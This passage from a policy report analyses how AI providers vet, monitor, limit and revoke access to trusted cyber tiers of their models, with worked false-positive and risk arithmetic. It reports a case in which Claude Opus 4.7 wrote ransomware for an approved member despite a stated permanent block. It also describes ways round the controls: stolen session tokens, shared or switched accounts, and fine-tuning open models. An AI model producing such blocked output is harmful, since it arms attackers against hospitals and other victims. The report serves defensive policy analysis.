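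Contractors are a particular weakness because the organisation may bear the penalty for what they do. If Anthropic withdraws the organisation's access, a contractor whose job ends next month may lose very little. Organisations can partly correct this through contracts and background checks, but they still have to know which outsiders have access, and an application form that lists the permanent security team may omit contractors.

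People can also share accounts without payment. A contractor might share access with friends out of curiosity or to impress them. Raising the price of accounts or arresting the operators of underground markets wouldn't deter that. So few people might be involved that their traffic would look like one busy employee's.

One known case can't show how often this happens. Groups that keep quiet and make ordinary-looking requests are less likely to become known, so the public record probably leaves out the most careful ones.

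### Evidence about trusted accounts

The large numbers in this trade are for ordinary access, and this evidence does not show that criminals regularly buy or steal accounts in trusted tiers. The relay surveys measure prices for general models, and Kirk does not say whether any stolen tokens came from users with looser safeguards. Google's incidents involved stolen computing resources and very large bills.

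It doesn't show that they can't, either. A stolen token works the same way whatever the account's tier, unless the provider adds further checks. A thief's main difficulty may be recognising which accounts are in a higher tier. Somebody who copies credentials from thousands of machines might sell a penetration tester's account, which took years of work to earn its trust, for the same price as a student's, because both appear in the file as a Claude login.

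A willing seller would ask for much more. Suppose a tester sees a 10% chance of being caught, which would cost them $500,000 in future earnings. Selling the account makes financial sense only for more than $50,000, and the risk of prison or a guilty conscience would raise that figure. A relay charging students $10 a month couldn't recover that sum, but a gang planning a $1 million extortion could.

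Stealing a credential from an approved organisation could be worse than stealing one person's account. On several cloud services, Anthropic's approval covers all of an organisation's workspaces, and the credentials in Google's incidents were often for corporate cloud accounts. A thief with such a credential might get the looser safeguards without knowing that the organisation had applied for them. The thief's requests for exploits would appear to come from an approved security firm, which Anthropic would expect to make such requests.

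## Watching and limiting users after they are admitted

Admission checks can't stop someone who steals a login from an approved security firm, or a member who passed the checks honestly and later took a bribe. To stop either, the provider has to notice what the account is doing and limit how much harm it can do in the meantime.

### Linking accounts

Providers link accounts by looking for things that unrelated customers rarely have in common.

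| What the accounts share | Why one operator's accounts would share it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment details | Each extra card costs money or effort | One employer pays for many staff |
| Device or software settings | The operator runs many accounts on the same machines | Colleagues have identical company laptops |
| Network address | The traffic leaves through the same servers | An office, a university or a privacy service |
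| Timing | One program divides the work among the accounts | People in one time zone work the same hours |
| Prompts | Each account does part of one project | Many people copy a popular template |

Anthropic used most of these signals against the distillation campaigns it reported in February. It attributed each campaign by matching internet addresses, infrastructure and request metadata (information about a request other than its text), sometimes with help from other companies that had seen the same actors. Metadata from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic also saw variations on ordinary-looking prompts, such as requests for careful data analysis, arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

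Anthropic has since built classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" systems to find such patterns, but its announcement gives no error rates for them. Errors are hard to avoid because there are so many pairs of accounts to compare. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If one operator runs 1,000 of them, only about 500,000 pairs, or one in a million, are truly linked. A signal that matches one in 10,000 unrelated pairs by chance would produce 50 million false matches. Requiring two independent signals of that kind would reduce the false matches to about 5,000. If half of the truly linked pairs shared both signals, 98% of the matches would be correct.

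The signals are often not independent, though. People in one office share an address, a payment card, working hours and probably a project. Accounts on the same approved team naturally look alike, so in a trusted tier the useful links are between accounts that should be unrelated. Two approved firms that pay with the same card deserve a closer look, as does an approved researcher whose laptop is also used for an account the company has banned.

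Linking accounts matters because providers often judge a user by their whole history of requests. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, point out that monitoring a user across sessions is less effective when the user can switch accounts, although switching has drawbacks for the user and may look unusual.

### Why most alarms can be false

When bad accounts are rare, even an accurate misuse detector flags mostly honest people, just as identity checks do. For example, a detector might catch 95% of bad accounts and wrongly flag 1% of good ones. These rates and the shares of bad accounts below are illustrative.

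| | All accounts | Applicants to a trusted tier |
|---|---|---|
| Number checked | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Bad ones among them | 1,000 | 500 |
| Bad ones flagged | 950 | 475 |
| Good ones flagged | 9,990 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are right | 9% | 83% |

If the company closed every flagged account in the first group, it would shut out more than ten honest users for each bad one. Checking those flags by hand, at half an hour each, would take about 5,500 hours. Checking the second group's flags would take 285 hours, or about seven weeks for one reviewer, and most of those flags would be right.

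The 83% figure applies to applicants. Once the company has turned away those it flagged, about 9,400 people remain, of whom 25 are bad. A second detector with the same error rates, monitoring their behavior, would flag 24 bad members and 94 good ones, so only a fifth of its flags would be right. One reviewer could check all 118 flags in a week and a half. Hand review is practical mainly because the tier is small, even when most of the flags are wrong.

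OpenAI's programme was roughly this size in April 2026, when it was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Anthropic's programme requires by default that people can review automated safety flags. Anthropic says this is why most customers can't yet use the programme through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that doesn't support such review.

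A detector trained on ordinary users would do much worse among security professionals, because their legitimate work resembles an attack. If it wrongly flagged 10% of honest members instead of 1%, about 940 of them would trigger alarms alongside the 24 bad ones. Reviewers would then need evidence beyond the request's resemblance to hacking, such as whether the member has permission to test the target or whether the volume of work fits the size of the member's team.

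### Login and keys

Both companies also try to make sure that the person using a trusted account is the one they approved, mainly through phishing-resistant login. A passkey or physical security key responds only to the genuine website, so a fake login page can't collect anything a thief could use later.

From 1 June 2026, OpenAI required individuals using its most permissive security models to turn on Advanced Account Security, which at the time accepted passkeys stored in software. OpenAI then told individual members to set up a physical key by 1 September. Organisations could instead attest that their own login system was phishing-resistant, a claim OpenAI has to take on trust. Advanced Account Security also turns off account recovery by text message and email, so a thief who hijacks someone's phone number can't use it to reset the login. But OpenAI warns that a member who loses every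 login method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

Anthropic's upper two tiers already require phishing-resistant login, and Defense Access will require it from 15 December 2026. Until then, Defense Access requires only some form of multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), even though it is the tier with no default limit on users.

Kirk said Okta had not yet seen a passkey in the sign-up fraud it tracks. That fraud involves new accounts, so the remark isn't evidence that passkeys protect existing accounts from theft. A thief with a stolen session token can get past multi-factor authentication, and some token sellers supply software that checks whether a token still works. A passkey also doesn't stop its owner from logging in and handing the laptop to someone else.

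API keys need a different defence because nobody is present to touch a security key. Until 15 December, Defense Access in the Claude Console, Anthropic's site for developers, allows only API keys that expire within seven days, and after that it won't allow any. The upper two tiers already require administrators to turn API keys off. Anthropic introduced a replacement in June that issues short-lived credentials with limited permissions (Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026)).

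A thief who steals a seven-day key at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average, so a reseller would have to keep finding new keys. But the key has an 86% chance of lasting at least one more day, which may be enough for a single attack. Credentials that last an hour would be much harder to use this way, unless the thief still controlled the machine that requests them.

Restricting access to known networks protects against stolen keys and tokens. Kirk recommends it because a token stolen from an approved office fails when used elsewhere. OpenAI already applies it to GPT-6 Cyber by default. The restriction does not stop insiders or attackers who have broken into an approved network and work from there.

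### Records that customers don't want kept

A provider can't review past requests that it didn't keep. Many business customers ask for zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store their requests or the model's answers. Security firms have particularly good reasons to want this, because a log of their clients' unpatched flaws would be valuable to a thief.

Anthropic requires data retention throughout its programme so that it can look for misuse and "detect bad actors". It has opened applications for some products built on Defense Access, provided that customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, and retention is compulsory for these products too. OpenAI's approval for Daybreak doesn't include zero retention by default. In April, Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's more permissive models might come with limits on zero retention, especially on other companies'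 platforms, where OpenAI can see less about who the user is and what they are doing.

As an exception, Anthropic lets organisations that already have a retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models use the programme for internal work with zero retention on every model. Oddly, this allows exempt customers to join on Amazon Bedrock, where customers whose flags Anthropic would want to review can't. An exemption may well reflect a long relationship and careful vetting, but vetting can't reveal that an employee's login has since been stolen.

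The companies are working on compromises. Anthropic plans a service called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which eligible organisations would store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI tells customers with zero retention to check that a system called Private Safety Processing is set up. A breach at the provider exposes less if the customer holds the records. But a dishonest customer might delete or withhold them, so how useful they are to investigators would depend on whether the provider can read them without the customer's cooperation.

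### Approved scope and permanent blocks

Anthropic and OpenAI both limit what an approval covers. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email sent to a new member on 2 September, limits the looser safeguards to the uses described in the application and to one account number. Any other account the member's team uses needs its own application. OpenAI limits Daybreak to the organisation, workspace and project it approved. Reduced refusals stay off until an administrator enables them, and in OpenAI's coding app each user must then switch them on.

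These settings protect against accidents, and against looser safeguards spreading to products that serve the public. They protect much less against a member who lies. OpenAI's policy on cyber abuse covers dual-use work done with malicious intent, without authorisation, or beyond the authorisation given. None of these is visible in a request to test a server. The model could ask for proof of permission, but a dishonest member could use the same model to forge a convincing letter.

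Permanent blocks don't depend on a member's honesty, because they apply to everyone. The September email lists ransomware, mass data theft, and command-and-control infrastructure (the servers an attacker uses to direct hijacked machines). If these blocks work, they should make a stolen or corrupted account less valuable.

In at least one reported case, limits on an admitted user failed. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, reports that Anthropic approved him within a few days in April but warned him that ransomware would stay off limits. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ransomware for him anyway. He concluded that the controls were more of a suggestion than a hard barrier, and he also had a low opinion of the verification process. His post includes no reply from Anthropic.

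Another approved member got the opposite result that month. Sunglasses' *Anthropic CVP — Run 1* (2026) describes testing three prompts on the same model, which answered two and blocked the one that was openly malicious. Three prompts are far too few to measure a failure rate, and Sunglasses presents its result as good news for Anthropic's approach. Helton's report is stronger evidence here, because a single success is enough to show that a supposedly permanent block can fail. The report doesn't show how often the block fails, or whether the model's code would have worked in a real attack. Both tests took place before Anthropic reorganised the programme in October, so the current models may behave differently.

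Even if a request in a blocked category gets through, the company might still flag it afterwards and close the account. Helton doesn't mention either consequence, but the company may treat a known researcher who publishes his test differently from a stranger who hides one.

The safeguards also stop some legitimate users. In an earlier version of its rules, Anthropic said it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake and to block some legitimate work by approved members. Members can report a wrong block through a form. Attackers can use the form too, so whoever reads the reports has to judge the same ambiguous requests that the classifier could not reliably sort.

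### Caps on use

A usage cap limits what someone can extract from an account before the company reacts. On Anthropic's Max and Ultra plans, members can use up to half of their weekly allowance on the Mythos and Fable models combined. They can buy credits to continue, so this cap limits costs more than misuse. The cap on team size is firmer. If an organisation in one of the upper tiers exceeds its number of seats in the Console, Anthropic suspends access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. Administrators count towards the total, so an organisation can't avoid the cap by giving extra people that role.

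Caps also help victims of theft. Kirk advises customers to set them on API keys, which would have helped the organisation that lost nearly $1 million to thieves. If a thief can spend $10,000 a day and the customer notices after ten days, the customer loses $100,000 without a cap, but only $5,000 with a cap of $500 a day. The same cap would do little to stop a thief who wants a single exploit and can get it for $50.

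### Taking access away

Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Serving outside customers without permission is an explicit ground for removal. Narrowing access is useful when a company suspects a violation but can't prove it, because the member can keep doing routine defence during the investigation.

Neither company's programme pages reveal how many members have misused their access, how many it has banned, or how many appeals succeeded. Ban counts alone would be hard to interpret. If OpenAI had banned five of 10,000 members, its admission checks could be working well, or its monitoring could be missing nearly all misuse. Outsiders would also need to know how the company found the five and how long each had been misusing the access.

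There is better evidence about people who lost access by mistake. In August 2026 a fault at OpenAI ended some members' access to Daybreak Blue, and OpenAI asked them to verify again (*Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on its developer forum). In another thread, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a member who had held Blue for more than a month says they verified again and were told they were ineligible. Support staff said they could not restore the old result or change the new one. OpenAI apologised for the error but warned that it would judge new applications by its current requirements and that reapplying didn't guarantee restored access.

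The threads don't explain why the second check failed, and OpenAI said the fault affected a limited number of users. Still, the outcome is harsh for someone who had done nothing wrong. The rule that each person may verify only one account makes this worse, because an honest researcher can't switch to another identity the way an attacker with rented ones can.

Companies can also be too slow to end people's access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence institute RUSI, calls this "access persistence", meaning that access continues after the authorised period and somebody exploits it. The report covers outside experts who test AI models, not ordinary customers. It rates the risk as medium for testers who can only send questions to a model and high for those with access to the computers that run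 it, where access is hardest to detect and revoke.

The ratings come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and the report doesn't measure how long any company takes to revoke access. Its example is also a poor fit, because a contractor for Anthropic left a folder of guidance open to the public, which is a leak rather than an expired permission that still worked. There was no evidence that anyone misused it. Hurel and colleagues still make sensible recommendations. They want credentials to expire automatically, and companies to look for dormant accounts and follow a checklist when someone's work ends.

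If a fifth of a 75-person team leaves each year and the firm takes a month to remove each of those 15 people, an average of 1.25 former members still have access at any moment. With a weekly review, the average is about 0.14. Anthropic can't easily remove former members itself, because it doesn't know who has left the firm. It could require administrators to confirm the list of users every month and suspend any seat they don't confirm.

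### Deposits, liability and shared bans

In the attacker's sums, a deposit that the company keeps after misuse did more than longer probation, but neither programme's published rules mention one.

Some honest applicants could not afford a deposit, and deposits would also give the company a financial interest in finding misuse. If the company automatically kept $2,000 for each flag in the million-account example, it would take nearly $20 million from honest users and $1.9 million from bad ones. An independent body could hold the money and decide disputes, but it would need to see the requests, which raises the same conflict over confidential records.

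The law could also make providers liable for harm their users cause. Helton compares AI companies to banks, which American law made liable for what criminals did with their services, even if the banks deliberately avoided finding out. He suspects that verification programmes may partly be preparation for similar lawsuits. Unlike reputation scores or subscription fees, liability would give a provider a reason to care about harm to people who aren't its customers, such as patients at a hospital that an attacker shuts down.

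Proving the connection between a model and an attack would be difficult. After a breach at the web-hosting company Vercel in April 2026, its chief executive said he strongly suspected that AI had sped up the attackers' work. A court would need to know which model they used and whether they would have succeeded without it. The shell-company experiments also give some reason to doubt that liability would improve screening, since banks that face heavy fines still barely distinguished risky customers from safe ones in their replies. Fear of liability might make AI companies collect more paperwork and refuse more students without catching many more attackers. A law could encourage good monitoring instead, for instance by reducing damages for companies that kept records and acted on warnings.

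Companies could also warn one another about users they ban. This would work like linking one attacker's accounts. An attacker who tries five comparable providers in turn, with a 5% chance of success at each, has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once. If the first ban reaches the other providers immediately, that chance falls to 5%.

Anthropic already passes technical indicators of distillation to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Hurel and colleagues recommend trying out wider sharing of information about access-related threats, and point to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, through which technology companies coordinate against terrorist material.

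A shared list would also spread mistakes. If five providers each wrongly ban one honest user in 1,000, a researcher who uses all five has about a 0.5% chance of losing one account. If every provider copied every ban, the researcher would have about the same chance of losing all five. With a shared list, the member whom OpenAI found ineligible in August might have lost access elsewhere too. Because of identity laundering, a name on the list may belong to someone whose passport was stolen. Competitors that jointly refuse a customer may also face legal challenges under competition law.

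It would be safer to share the evidence and let each company decide for itself. Another provider can use a shared card number or server address as a reason to review an account without assuming that the person named on it is guilty. This is slower than an automatic ban, so an attacker has more time, but people would have a chance to correct errors before they spread.

### When the attacker can use an open-weight model

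All of these controls depend on the provider running the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and use it on their own hardware, where the developer can't monitor requests or withdraw access. Brown and colleagues add that modest further training can undo such a model's safety training. An attacker has little reason to fake an identity or spend months building a good record if an open model can already do the harmful task well.

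A trusted tier therefore mainly protects the capabilities that the best restricted model has and the best open one lacks. When Brown and colleagues wrote, open models had historically trailed by at least six months, and the gap was closing. A capability that appeared in a restricted model in January would be available to everyone by July if the gap were six months, or by April if it were three. The tier would still matter, because restricted models would have gained new capabilities by then, but it would only ever protect fairly recent ones.

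Hosted models can keep an advantage over equally capable open ones. Brown and colleagues give the example of an attacker whose computer produces one token (a short piece of text) per second, while the provider's produces 100. If an agent has to try thousands of approaches, a task that takes a day on the provider's hardware could take about three months on the attacker's. The provider may also connect its model to tools or private data that the attacker doesn't have. A criminal group with money can rent fast hardware, though, so the speed advantage is greatest against individuals.

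Open models also limit how strict a provider can be. A defender who dislikes data retention or loses access through an error can switch to an open model too. The provider has then turned away an honest user and learns nothing about the attackers who also switched. This is a reason to save the most intrusive checks for abilities that open models lack, and to relax them once those models catch up.

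The value of a temporary lead depends on what defenders can do with it. In computer security, an open model released six months later can't exploit a flaw that everyone has already patched, but many organisations take longer than six months to install patches. In biology the delay helps less, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer than a few months.
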